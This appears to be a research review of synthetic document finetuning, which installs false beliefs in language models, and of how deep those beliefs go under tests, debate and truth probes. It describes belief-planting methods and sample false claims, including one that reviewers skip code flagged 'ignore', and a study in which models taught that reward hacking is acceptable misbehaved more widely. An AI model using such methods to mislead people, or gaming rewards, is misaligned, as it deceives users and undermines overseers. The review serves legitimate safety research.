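Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and less plausible claims needed more. Repetition can partly replace new text. With the number of training steps fixed, plausible claims took hold about as well when the model saw a much smaller set of documents many times. Repetition worked less well for the implausible claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment telling them to ignore it. Belief in this claim on open questions fell from 80 to 50 per cent when 2,000 repeated documents replaced 40,000 different ones.

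Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic documents worked better than the same amount of plain explanation. When Wang and colleagues taught models about real events that happened after the models' original training, synthetic documents worked about as well as real web documents with the same number of tokens.

### How plausible the claim is

Slocum and colleagues sort their 24 false claims into four groups by how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows.

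| Group | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
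| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Wang and colleagues used a similar scheme without the subtle group and classed the cake claim as egregious. When they showed a trained model the true and false accounts side by side, it chose the false one less often the more implausible the claim was.

The original model's probabilities predict fairly well how successfully a false claim can be installed. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. This probability explained close to 60 per cent of the variation in success on most of their tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were less informative. Both results are based on only 24 claims.

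False beliefs were no harder to install in larger models, even though these should contain more information that contradicts the false claim. Across several model families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in it stayed level or grew with model size.

### Documents compared with questions and answers

In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) report results that seem to count against training on documents. They finetuned two Gemini 1.5 models on facts in several formats, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact in each format. Question-and-answer pairs were among the best formats on nearly every test, and Wikipedia-style articles were among the worst. Training on question-and-answer pairs worked better than training on articles even when the test was to fill a gap in a Wikipedia-style article. In a separate experiment, they trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on 259 real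 Wikipedia articles about sport and weather in 2024. After 40 passes through the articles, it answered only 11 per cent of questions about them correctly.

They also found that the models had more trouble learning numbers than other facts. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but the exact number wrong, which would be a problem for a claim about 450°F.

The amount of text probably explains much of the difference. Ten thousand characters is roughly 2,500 tokens, while SDF uses 20 million tokens for one universe context. Even if the context contains ten key facts, each gets hundreds of times as much text. Each of the Wikipedia-style articles also contained many unrelated details, whereas SDF documents repeat the same few facts. Zhao and colleagues limit their conclusions to datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expect different trends in training that resembles continued pretraining.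 In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, belief had barely begun to appear at a million tokens.

Slocum and colleagues made a more direct comparison by generating conversations instead of documents. In one, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks what to read about baking temperatures. The assistant replies that professionals universally use 450°F, makes up several benefits and cites a real textbook. Training on both sides of these conversations worked as well as training on documents. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, worked less well.

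At this scale, documents have no clear advantage over conversations, and the contrary result from small datasets doesn't carry over. After question-and-answer training, Zhao and colleagues' models did poorly when they had to use a new fact as one step in a longer argument, a weakness that matters for belief. Worked examples of such arguments helped more than question-and-answer pairs, but scores stayed low.

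### Documents that call the claim false

If it hardly matters who makes a claim, a warning that the claim is false might not matter much either. *Negation Neglect* (2026) trained models on documents that repeatedly called a claim false. Belief in the claim still rose from 2.5 per cent to 88.6 per cent, compared with 92.4 per cent after training on documents without the warnings. The warnings therefore reduced the increase by only about 4 per cent.

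Models mostly learned a negation when it was part of the claim itself, as in "cakes do not bake at 450°F". This may be because sentences contribute separate terms to the next-token loss. When a document states the claim in one sentence and rejects it in another, learning the claim makes the first sentence easier to predict, even if the model learns nothing from the second. If every sentence about the temperature contains "not", the model has no plain assertion to learn from. Localised edits usually failed even with this kind of negation, as inserting a negated statement with AlphaEdit tended to make Llama 3 give the answer that the statement denied.

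The result seems to conflict with the finding that documents should be consistent. One possible explanation is that an inconsistent document about cakes supplies another answer, 350°F, which the model also learns, while a warning that 450°F is wrong supplies no alternative.

### Training one model to accept any claim

SDF needs a new set of documents and a new training run for each universe context. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains a single model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. Each training example has a fact in the field, followed by a document that treats the fact as true, and only the document counts towards the loss. The fact replaces the fixed tag used in ordinary SDF. After training, the researchers fill the field with a fact that was not in the training data and use the model as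 a normal chat model.

The training data also include some true facts, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the field as a sign that its contents are false. In other examples, the field is missing, empty or filled with something irrelevant, and an ordinary request is paired with the original model's answer. These examples teach the model to behave as before when the field doesn't bear on the question.

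A response counts as belief only if it follows the fact and never mentions the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unseen facts from the same generator as the training facts, the original Qwen3-8B scored 0.09. Training on 100 facts raised the score to 0.65, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1, reaching 0.86 at 10,000 facts. Scores on false facts from two public datasets rose in the same way but were lower.

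Part of the improvement comes from the model no longer naming its source. In a smaller experiment, 30 per cent of the original model's responses followed the fact, but only 8 per cent did so without mentioning the prompt. After training on 40 facts with 500 documents each, the figures rose to 57 and 32 per cent. A model that stops saying "according to the facts provided" may now treat the fact as its own knowledge, or may just have learned to leave out the phrase.

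Models with prompt-conditioned SDF handled indirect questions and rough estimates nearly as well as models with ordinary SDF on the same fact, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. The gap was larger when the user challenged the answer. In one test, the user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references state the opposite. Models with ordinary SDF kept to the false fact more often. This is perhaps to be expected, because prompt-conditioned SDF never trains the weights on the fact in question, so they keep any information they already contained about the truth.

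The researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward the model for following the fact without mentioning the prompt. The model then stuck to the fact more often when the user pushed back, though still less often than with ordinary SDF, and it did slightly worse on questions that assume the true fact. The reward penalised the same mentions of the prompt that the belief score counts as failures, so a higher score after this training is weak evidence of belief. The model's activations, read with a tool called the Jacobian lens, provide some independent evidence.

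### Unprompted mentions

SDF can make a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and unanimous approval. The model then mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. When asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it worked the drug's trial results into a scene.

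Such mentions were much more common when training used the synthetic documents alone. Adding web pages reduced them, and adding the masked tag reduced them further with little effect on belief. The subject still came up somewhat more often than with the original model. Using 8,000 documents instead of 40,000 also reduced the mentions but weakened the belief.

### A poorer sense of what is real

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that SDF can also change a model's answers about things the documents never mention. Synthetic documents often contain invented companies and people, which the model has to learn to treat as real. The model then begins to treat unrelated inventions as real too, an effect the researchers call reality drift.

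To measure the drift, they give the model a prompt such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Tavoxidine is an invented name. Before SDF, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 per cent chance of being real and Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, 3 per cent. After SDF, these rose to 55 and 53 per cent. The documents in this experiment described hidden habits for the model to adopt, such as promoting itself, and training used no masked tag.

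Nutter and colleagues suspect that SDF interferes with the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into a chat model. Their remedy, grafting, trains on the documents before those stages and adds the resulting weight change to the finished chat model:

θ_grafted = θ_chat + Δ,

where Δ is the change that SDF makes to the earlier model's weights. The table shows the average probability of being real, in per cent, that Qwen3-14B gave to two kinds of things that don't exist.

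| Training | Well-known fiction | Made-up names |
|---|---|---|
| SDF on the chat model | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| SDF on the chat model, with masked tag | 25.7 | 27.7 |
| Grafting | 29.9 | 23.2 |
| Grafting, with masked tag | 16.0 | 9.7 |

The tag roughly halved the drift, so models trained with Slocum and colleagues' full recipe probably drift less than the Harry Potter figure suggests. But the tag also lowered the score for the installed habits by 12.8 points out of 100 in ordinary SDF and by 9.6 points in grafted models. Slocum and colleagues saw little such drop, perhaps because they installed factual claims rather than habits.

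Grafting has a drawback too, which is that the installed habits and beliefs are weaker. In Llama 3.3 70B, the score for the installed habits was 42.5 with grafting and 74.6 with ordinary SDF. The loss was smaller when Nutter and colleagues installed five false facts in Qwen3-14B. Belief reached 82 per cent with grafting and 93 per cent with ordinary SDF, and grafting avoided 73 per cent of the drift on made-up names. Prompt-conditioned SDF also preserved most of the original model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

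### Other changes to the model

Ordinary SDF made Qwen3-14B's preferences less consistent. Nutter and colleagues repeatedly asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 500 items, and scored how far its choices differed from chance. The score fell from 65.3 to 33.4 out of 100. The model's average on tests of knowledge, instruction following and tool use also fell, from 80.7 to 75.1. Wang and colleagues had found hardly any loss of ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku or Llama 3.3 70B, so the damage seems to depend on the model and the training recipe.

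Smaller models may also be more likely to change unrelated beliefs. In *what happens when you train models on false facts*, a model with 3 billion parameters adjusted related beliefs as expected but also changed control beliefs, which should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters changed the control beliefs less but didn't always adjust the related ones.

Training a model on documents can also affect what it learns later, and not always in the intended way. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task instead of solving it. Models that learn to do this in training often begin to misbehave in unrelated situations. To prevent this, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then described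 reward hacking favourably, even in a debate. But when it later learned to cheat on coding problems, it misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. Putting the same message in the prompt during the coding training did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical positions did work as intended, since models that then learned to cheat also adopted those positions. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF adds new associations more reliably than it overrides old ones. In both cases the model seemed to have accepted what the documents taught, so its answers before the later training did not show which attempt would fail.

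## Whether an installed belief survives use and argument

A model that says cakes bake at 450°F may only have learned to say so. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how far an installed claim behaves like knowledge from ordinary training, and they measure three parts of it. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks and reasoning that involve it only indirectly. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim after further reasoning or when challenged. Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements. The tests of generality and robustness use only the model's written output.

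Slocum and colleagues installed 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, one at a time. Nine were egregious, five were subtle, five concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff, and five concerned events after it. They compared SDF with AlphaEdit and prompting. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) that argued for the claim as convincingly as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best.

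| Test | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Do a job in which the claim matters | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Answer a question about a consequence of the claim | What heat safety rules does a commercial bakery need? |
| Rough estimate | Calculate a quantity that the claim would change | What do bakeries spend on maintaining equipment? |
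| Open question | Answer a direct question | Did Kansas voters pass the 2022 abortion amendment? |
| Self-doubt | Answer the open question after an instruction to distrust its training | As above |
| Criticism | Find the error in a text that states the claim, then answer again | As above |
| Debate | Defend its answer for four turns against another model | As above |

Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, compared each answer with a true and a false account of the subject and decided which account the answer fitted. The score is the share of answers that fitted the false account, excluding answers too vague to classify.

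### Using the claim in other tasks

Prompted models and SDF models both used most of the claims in all three tests of generality, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. The egregious claims did worse than the others in practical tasks. Some claims affected answers on distant topics. For example, after SDF on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

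One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously choose prices that match Fibonacci ratios, which the documents credit to an invented researcher, Elena Marconi. Slocum and colleagues asked models to repair a trading algorithm. The SDF model built the Fibonacci effect into its design and cited Marconi's research. The AlphaEdit model instead designed a trading alert system that used Fibonacci levels as only one of several ordinary indicators. The request mentioned that traders seem to place orders at certain percentage levels, which was a strong hint, but it didn't name Marconi, so the SDF model must have recalled her research from its training.

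The rough estimates are less informative than they seem, because the judge's instructions were to look for specific details of the false account. An answer can therefore pass by including the claim even if the claim makes no difference to the number. When the question was how much tuition certain American finance programmes bring in, the prompted model's answer included the Fibonacci effect as a reason for their popularity and gave $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model's answer left the effect out and gave $23.4 million.

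This may favour SDF, because even with the masked tag and the web pages, SDF models mention the claim somewhat too readily. In its tuition estimate, the SDF model repeated several details from the universe context, including a hedge fund's 23 per cent improvement in prediction. Repeating them is weaker evidence of belief than working out a consequence that the documents don't contain.

The results in other languages are harder to explain as repetition. All the training documents were in English, but SDF models gave the false answer about as often when the researchers asked the open questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Localised edits have done much worse when tested in a language other than the one used for the edit.

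### Doubt, criticism and debate

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution, with about 59 per cent voting against it. The installed claim is that the amendment passed by 52 to 48 per cent.

In the self-doubt test, the model reads that it was recently finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still said the amendment had passed and gave the false margin, while the prompted model said voters had defeated it. Across the 24 claims, this instruction lowered belief only slightly in SDF models but substantially in prompted ones. The prompted models evidently still had the true answer in their weights and used it when the instruction cast doubt on the prompt.

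The criticism test gave a similar result. The SDF model read its own account of the Kansas vote and was told that a different model with some false beliefs had written it. It found no fault with the stated vote result and instead raised a confused point about whether the courts had blocked a six-week abortion ban. The prompted model identified the error immediately. SDF models missed the error in most claims outside the egregious group, although they found it somewhat more often when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves.

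This test needs a control in which SDF models look for errors in texts about other false claims. Slocum and colleagues don't describe one. Nutter and colleagues warn that reality drift can confound experiments that use SDF. A model that had drifted might miss errors in general, even if it didn't believe the installed claim.

In the debates, SDF models usually kept to the claim and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, while prompted models often abandoned the claim. But the opponent's arguments in the published Kansas debates are weak. The opponent argues that a 52–48 result is too narrow to have immediate legal effects, and that a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" would not lead to a six-week ban. Neither point shows that the amendment failed, since an amendment can pass narrowly. The opponent never gives the actual result, and several of its messages break off mid-sentence. The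 SDF model could answer most of the objections with details from its documents, such as high turnout in rural counties.

### Contradictory evidence

Slocum and colleagues also confronted models with known facts that conflict with the installed claim. SDF models rarely abandoned the claim. They tended to reply that the matter required a nuanced understanding, without resolving the conflict.

A full account of the truth had much more effect. When the true universe context was presented as the result of a web search by the model, belief in the false claim fell substantially. The researchers then ran the test in reverse, giving the unedited model search results that supported the false claim. For most types of claim, it accepted the falsehood about as readily as the SDF model had accepted the truth. The installed beliefs were therefore no weaker than real knowledge in this respect, because Llama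 accepts apparently authoritative search results in either case. The same text had less effect when a user supplied it, and the least effect in the system prompt.

Other research also suggests that a model's ordinary beliefs are a low standard for installed beliefs to meet. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) trained six models to resist persuasion, using conversations in which they had previously given way. On similar held-out conversations, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6 per cent of the time, but the Llama models, including Llama 3.3 70B, resisted less than 14 per cent. The conversations were chosen because the model was vulnerable, so the results don't show how often it gives way in general. But they suggest that the debates should have included true beliefs for comparison. If Llama abandoned true beliefs more easily than installed ones, SDF would be producing beliefs that are harder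 to argue away than ordinary knowledge.

### Whether the model is only pretending

According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), researchers can't assume that a model believes what SDF was meant to install. The model may be playing a role, or it may hold the belief only in some contexts. The paper points out that the same doubts apply to any belief that people attribute to a model, so training on documents does not avoid them.

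Two experiments by Slocum and colleagues are evidence that the SDF model is not merely pretending to believe the installed claim. In one, they told the unedited model to pretend that a claim was true. It pretended convincingly on ordinary questions, but much less convincingly when they told it to examine its reasoning. In the other, they put the pretending model and the SDF model in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model did.

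In the other experiment, they finetuned a model on conversations that supported the claim, each with a system prompt that called the claim false and told the model to pretend. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model no longer asserted the claim. A model can therefore learn to confine a falsehood to a role, but ordinary SDF has a different effect. A model could still pass both tests through a subtler kind of role-play, if it had learned to speak as someone from the invented world whenever the subject came up, without any instruction to pretend.

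### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

After SDF on a false inverse cube law of gravity, the model used the law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers gave it a text stating the law and asked it to find the error, it identified the law as false. The model does not believe the law by the operational definition used here, because its answer isn't stable across situations.

The model's behaviour resembles the "multi-verse" state that Davidson and colleagues found, in which models accepted both an old answer and its replacement. When the model solves a physics problem, it needs a formula, and its recent training supplies one. When it is asked to find an error, it compares that formula with its other information about gravity, most of which SDF leaves unchanged. The Kansas claim conflicts with less of the model's information, because it contradicts reports of only one event.

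For egregious claims, the hardest test was one in which the model reads full true and false accounts and judges which is more likely. Neither prompting nor SDF did well on it. Adding the most convincing system prompt to an SDF model slightly strengthened belief in the subtle claims and in those about events before the cutoff, but significantly weakened belief in the egregious ones, possibly because strongly asserting an absurd claim in a prompt draws attention to it.

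A small independent project found the same weakness. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs via Synthetic Document Finetuning*, the GitHub user RecreationalMath repeated Wang and colleagues' earlier SDF study with Llama 3.1 8B, using 16 of the study's claims and 2,000 documents per claim. The table shows how much more often the model preferred the false account to the true one after training.

| Type of claim | Number of claims | Average increase, in percentage points |
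|---|---|---|
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 4 | 45 |
| After the knowledge cutoff | 4 | 25 |
| Egregious | 8 | 11 |

The order of the first two rows could be chance, because there are so few claims and only one training run for each. These rows are also hard to compare because a model may already find a claim about a recent event plausible, which leaves less room for an increase.

RecreationalMath also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the same claims. The two measures rose together for only 4 of the 16 claims. For three egregious claims, the model chose the false answer more often on the multiple-choice questions but did not come to prefer the false account. For five others, the preference changed but the multiple-choice score didn't, because poorly written wrong options made the false answer attractive even before training. Using only one type of question can therefore overstate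 or understate the effect of training on the model's belief.

Implausible claims can still influence a model's answers to indirect questions. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the singer Ed Sheeran winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres, with warnings that this was false. According to a news report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the models predicted an easy win for Sheeran when a user who runs the distance in 12 seconds asked who would win a race between them in 2024. This does not show that the false claim would survive if the models were asked to look for the error.

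### Longer reasoning

A model that spends longer on a question has more chance to detect conflicts between an installed claim and other information it has learned. To test this, Slocum and colleagues installed six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. Two claims were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the cutoff.

They lengthened the reasoning by asking for between 0 and 30 steps of thought, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, or forcing it to use an exact number of tokens. To enforce the token count, they cut off reasoning that ran too long and suppressed the token that ends the reasoning when the model would have stopped early. In every case, they also told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether the answer contradicted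 anything else it knew.

None of the four methods consistently reduced belief. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases. These switches were usually to the truth for egregious claims and to the falsehood for more plausible ones. In one example, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its conclusion was still that 450°F was best. More reasoning also didn't help much when the model was shown both the true and the false account.

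The longest reasoning in these tests was about 1,200 tokens, because beyond that Qwen only repeated itself. This is short compared with what reasoning models now produce on hard problems. Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training doesn't reward models for questioning their own factual beliefs. If they are right, rewarding this kind of checking could change the result.

### Larger and newer models

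Belief scores rose with model size on two-option multiple-choice questions and in the side-by-side comparison of true and false accounts. They had little room to rise on open questions, where small models already scored close to the maximum. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from the same amount of finetuning data.

They developed their recipe on Llama 3.3 70B, which also had the highest belief scores of the open models. Gemma 3, and Qwen 3 with its reasoning switched off, sometimes scored about 20 points lower on the two harder tests. The GPT-4.1 models also showed strong belief, and the largest showed the most. The researchers trained these models on conversations because OpenAI doesn't offer training on plain documents.

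More capable models might also recognise what SDF is doing. To test this, Slocum and colleagues first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explains SDF, then installed the false claims. The model believed the claims as strongly as it did without the blog post. Adding the post to the system prompt after SDF also made no difference. However, the model had no particular reason to apply the post to its own beliefs, so it may have known about SDF without suspecting that anyone had used it.

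Few studies have repeated these tests on newer reasoning models. The closest, from November 2026, is *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, which tested 25 SDF models, all versions of Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and each with one false claim installed. As in the original study, these models kept to the false claim more often than prompted models when a question assumed the truth or when the user pushed back without giving evidence. Qwen3-8B is smaller than the two models Slocum and colleagues used for their main behavioural tests, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B, so this replication tests reasoning but not greater ability.

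Mayne and colleagues used larger and newer models, including Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and found that training on documents installed false claims in all of them. This is evidence that the method still works on such models, but it doesn't show whether the beliefs survive long reasoning or debate. RecreationalMath tried an experiment with a small reasoning model but discarded the results because the model's reasoning had run past the length limit and the program had recorded the first "A" or "B" in the unfinished text as the answer. The same faulty scores had appeared on two computing platforms, which at first looked like a successful replication.

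### How fair the comparison with AlphaEdit is

AlphaEdit started at a disadvantage because it can only replace one object with another in a short statement, while each universe context is a narrative of several paragraphs. Slocum and colleagues therefore turned every clause into a separate sentence and had Claude rewrite it in that form. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't specify which amendment. A longer one can name the state, year and subject, but the key at the subject's last token then also reflects all the words before it, so a question worded differently may not produce the same key.

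The researchers tried to compensate by making many differently worded edits for each statement, but this didn't consistently improve the results. Their description of AlphaEdit also differs from the original method in some details. For instance, they write that it changes the "up-projection" matrix, whereas the original changes the matrix that produces the layer's output. If they did edit the up-projection matrix, rather than just misdescribing the method, this could have weakened the edits considerably.

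The comparison shows that AlphaEdit is a poor way to install a detailed story, but not how it would compare with SDF on a simple fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome. Tests designed for localised edits are better evidence about simple facts, and edited models have failed them in similar ways, on reverse questions, descriptions of the subject and true-or-false judgements. A direct comparison would use both methods to install the same fact triple and then apply the same seven tests.

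Leaving out ambiguous answers also affects the scores. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers fit the false account, 10 fit the true account and 60 are ambiguous. The belief score is 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent, although the model endorsed the claim in only 30 per cent of its answers. This could matter in the debates. By the end of one published debate, the prompted model admitted that its story about Kansas had problems but never said that the amendment had failed. If the judge called such an answer ambiguous, the score would not reflect the model's loss of confidence in the claim.

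The judge's instructions also differed between tests. In practical tasks, the judge was told to treat vague answers as ambiguous, so they didn't count. In questions about causal implications, it was told to treat an answer that never mentioned the false claim as fitting the truth. If an edited model ignored the claim, its score would therefore be low for causal implications but might not change for practical tasks. The scores are more useful for comparing methods within a test than for comparing tests.

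Claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff are the least informative test cases. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and installed the claim that they hadn't happened. The unedited model often treated these false versions as more plausible than the truth, so it already scored highly. The scores also exclude refusals, which made up about 50 per cent of the unedited model's responses to open questions about these events, compared with 20 per cent of the SDF model's.

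### Training that changes opinions but not behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about SDF. It finetuned models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The training changed the attitudes they expressed in answer to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in practical tasks.

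The same study finetuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions. The effect weakened as questions moved further from the original topics, but the training still influenced a practical task that measured gender bias. The study concludes that training on stated preferences carries over to behaviour more readily than training on documents that present facts.

Part of the disagreement with Slocum and colleagues may come from what the practical tasks required. A program for a smart oven needs a baking temperature, so a model that believes the cake claim has an obvious place to use it. A belief about factory farming doesn't determine how a model should answer a request for a chicken recipe. To change its answer, the model would also have to care about the animals' welfare and consider it more important than simply fulfilling the request. An unchanged recipe would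 therefore be weak evidence that the model had rejected the documents. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and say that their results may not extend to beliefs about values.

The format of the training data could also matter. Conversations worked better than documents in the ICML study, which fits what Zhao and colleagues found with small datasets, but Slocum and colleagues found no such advantage with much more text. The ICML study's conversations and documents also differed in subject, and one set expressed opinions while the other presented facts, so format may not explain the result.

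Other evidence supports the distinction between accepting a claim and acting on its moral implications. Jose and Stastny's model defended reward hacking in debate but still misbehaved more widely after it learned to cheat. To separate the possible causes, researchers could present the same facts about factory farming to one model in documents and to another in conversations. They could then give both models a task that depends only on the facts, such as estimating a farm's veterinary costs, and one that also depends on values, such as planning a menu.

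## What probes of the model's internal state show

A model might defend a false claim in debate while its activations still represent the claim as false. A probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as truth from activations, can test for this without relying on the model's answers. Researchers have applied probes to claims installed by prompts and by SDF, but disagree about what the results mean.

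### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements labelled true or false and save the activation vector a at the last token of each, usually from a middle layer. They then fit a vector w and a constant b so that

p(true) = σ(w · a + b)

is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. In the simplest version, the mass-mean probe, w is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones.

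Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the averages are (4, 1) for true statements and (2, 1) for false ones. Then w is (2, 0), and setting b to −6 puts the boundary halfway between the averages. If "Cakes bake at 450°F" has the activation (2.2, 3) before SDF, the probe gives it a 0.17 probability of being true. If SDF moves the activation to (3.7, 3), the probability rises to 0.80. The probe now classifies the statement as true, although its training data included no statements about cakes.

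If a probe classifies a claim as false before an edit and true afterward, the model's activations for that claim now resemble those for unrelated true statements along the one direction the probe measures. This change doesn't establish what that direction represents.

### The standard test

Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false statements that assigned things to categories, such as a statement that a Colombian airline is a company. For each installed claim, they took 40 questions with one true and one false option and ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer filled in. A question counted towards belief only if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false, so a probe that classified everything as true would have scored zero.

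Probes gave high truth scores to most of the false claims introduced by prompting or synthetic document finetuning (SDF), but not to the most egregious ones. In these models, the probes also classified the facts that the claims replaced as false.

Prompting could also flip the probe's reading, but prompted models often gave up the same claims when challenged, so a flipped reading isn't enough for belief in the operational sense. Telling the models that they had been finetuned on something false lowered the probe's belief score more in prompted models than in SDF models. The scores were more moderate when the researchers put the claims into ordinary conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. But the unedited model already scored highly on the conversations, so the probe probably doesn't work well on them.

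### A probe trained to find installed falsehoods

The standard probe isn't trained on installed claims, so it can't learn what might distinguish them. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They used the same kind of synthetic documents to install 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and installed nothing about 20 other subjects. They then trained a probe on true and false statements about 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

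This probe classified most of the installed falsehoods as false. It misclassified all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five claims about earlier events.

The researchers included the installed true claims so that the probe would not simply learn to recognise synthetic training data. When they left these claims out, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff, though two still often passed as true, and the claims about later events still passed. SDF evidently leaves traces unrelated to truth.

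Slocum and colleagues describe the undetected claims as linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The test shows only that a direction learned from the other subjects did not carry over to these claims. A different direction, or a probe trained on more examples, might still separate them from real knowledge. The claims about events after the cutoff are also easy cases, as they were in the behavioural tests.

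### Why a detectable claim may still be believed

A probe could separate installed claims from a model's other knowledge by detecting something about where they came from. Similarly, people can often tell facts they learned at school from facts they read in a newspaper without doubting either.

To find out what information the stricter probe used, Slocum and colleagues compared a mass-mean version of it with the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, many of which respond to one recognisable kind of text. They examined the 20 features most closely aligned with the probe, either positively or negatively.

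| What the feature responds to | Example | Pushes the probe towards |
|---|---|---|
| False geography and history | Toronto is the capital of Canada | False |
| Conspiracy theories and unproven claims | Nuclear bombs don't exist | False |
| Impossible hypothetical situations | A baseball thrown at 90 per cent of the speed of light | False |
| What is statistically or socially normal | Data points that are not outliers | True |
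| Cautious or traditional choices | Avoiding risk | True |
| Labels in classification tasks | The word "true" or "false" | True |

The features for normal things and cautious choices probably appear because the documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. A probe that relies on these features could detect an installed claim because the documents presented it as surprising, even if the model fully accepted it.

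The other features are harder to dismiss. Those for false statements and conspiracy theories suggest that the model still represents some of the installed claims as false. The one for hypothetical situations suggests something closer to imagination than belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that both represent the world in some way, but only belief is judged correct or incorrect by whether it is true. A model could represent inverse cube gravity in detail and use it in calculations without representing it as true of the real world. The analysis covers the probe as a whole, so it doesn't show which features exposed which claims.

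### Nearby beliefs and prior confidence

If a model comes to believe that astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024, it should also assign a higher probability to the claim that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. A small independent experiment tested this in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used a mass-mean probe trained on statements about Spanish–English translations. The probe averaged about 93.5 per cent accuracy in tests on the larger model.

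The experiment installed three egregious claims, each in a separate copy of the model. For each claim, it tested the probe on 20 statements that would be more likely if the claim were true, and on their negations. The table shows the probe's average probability of truth before and after SDF.

| Installed claim | Model size | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
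| False cake-baking advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| False cake-baking advice | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics varies by place | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Mathematics varies by place | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

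The installed claim always became more probable, but in the larger model, related statements also became more probable only for the claim about mathematics. By this measure, the larger model could treat the cake advice as true without treating its implications as true, although the behavioural tests found that Llama 3.3 70B did treat such implications as true.

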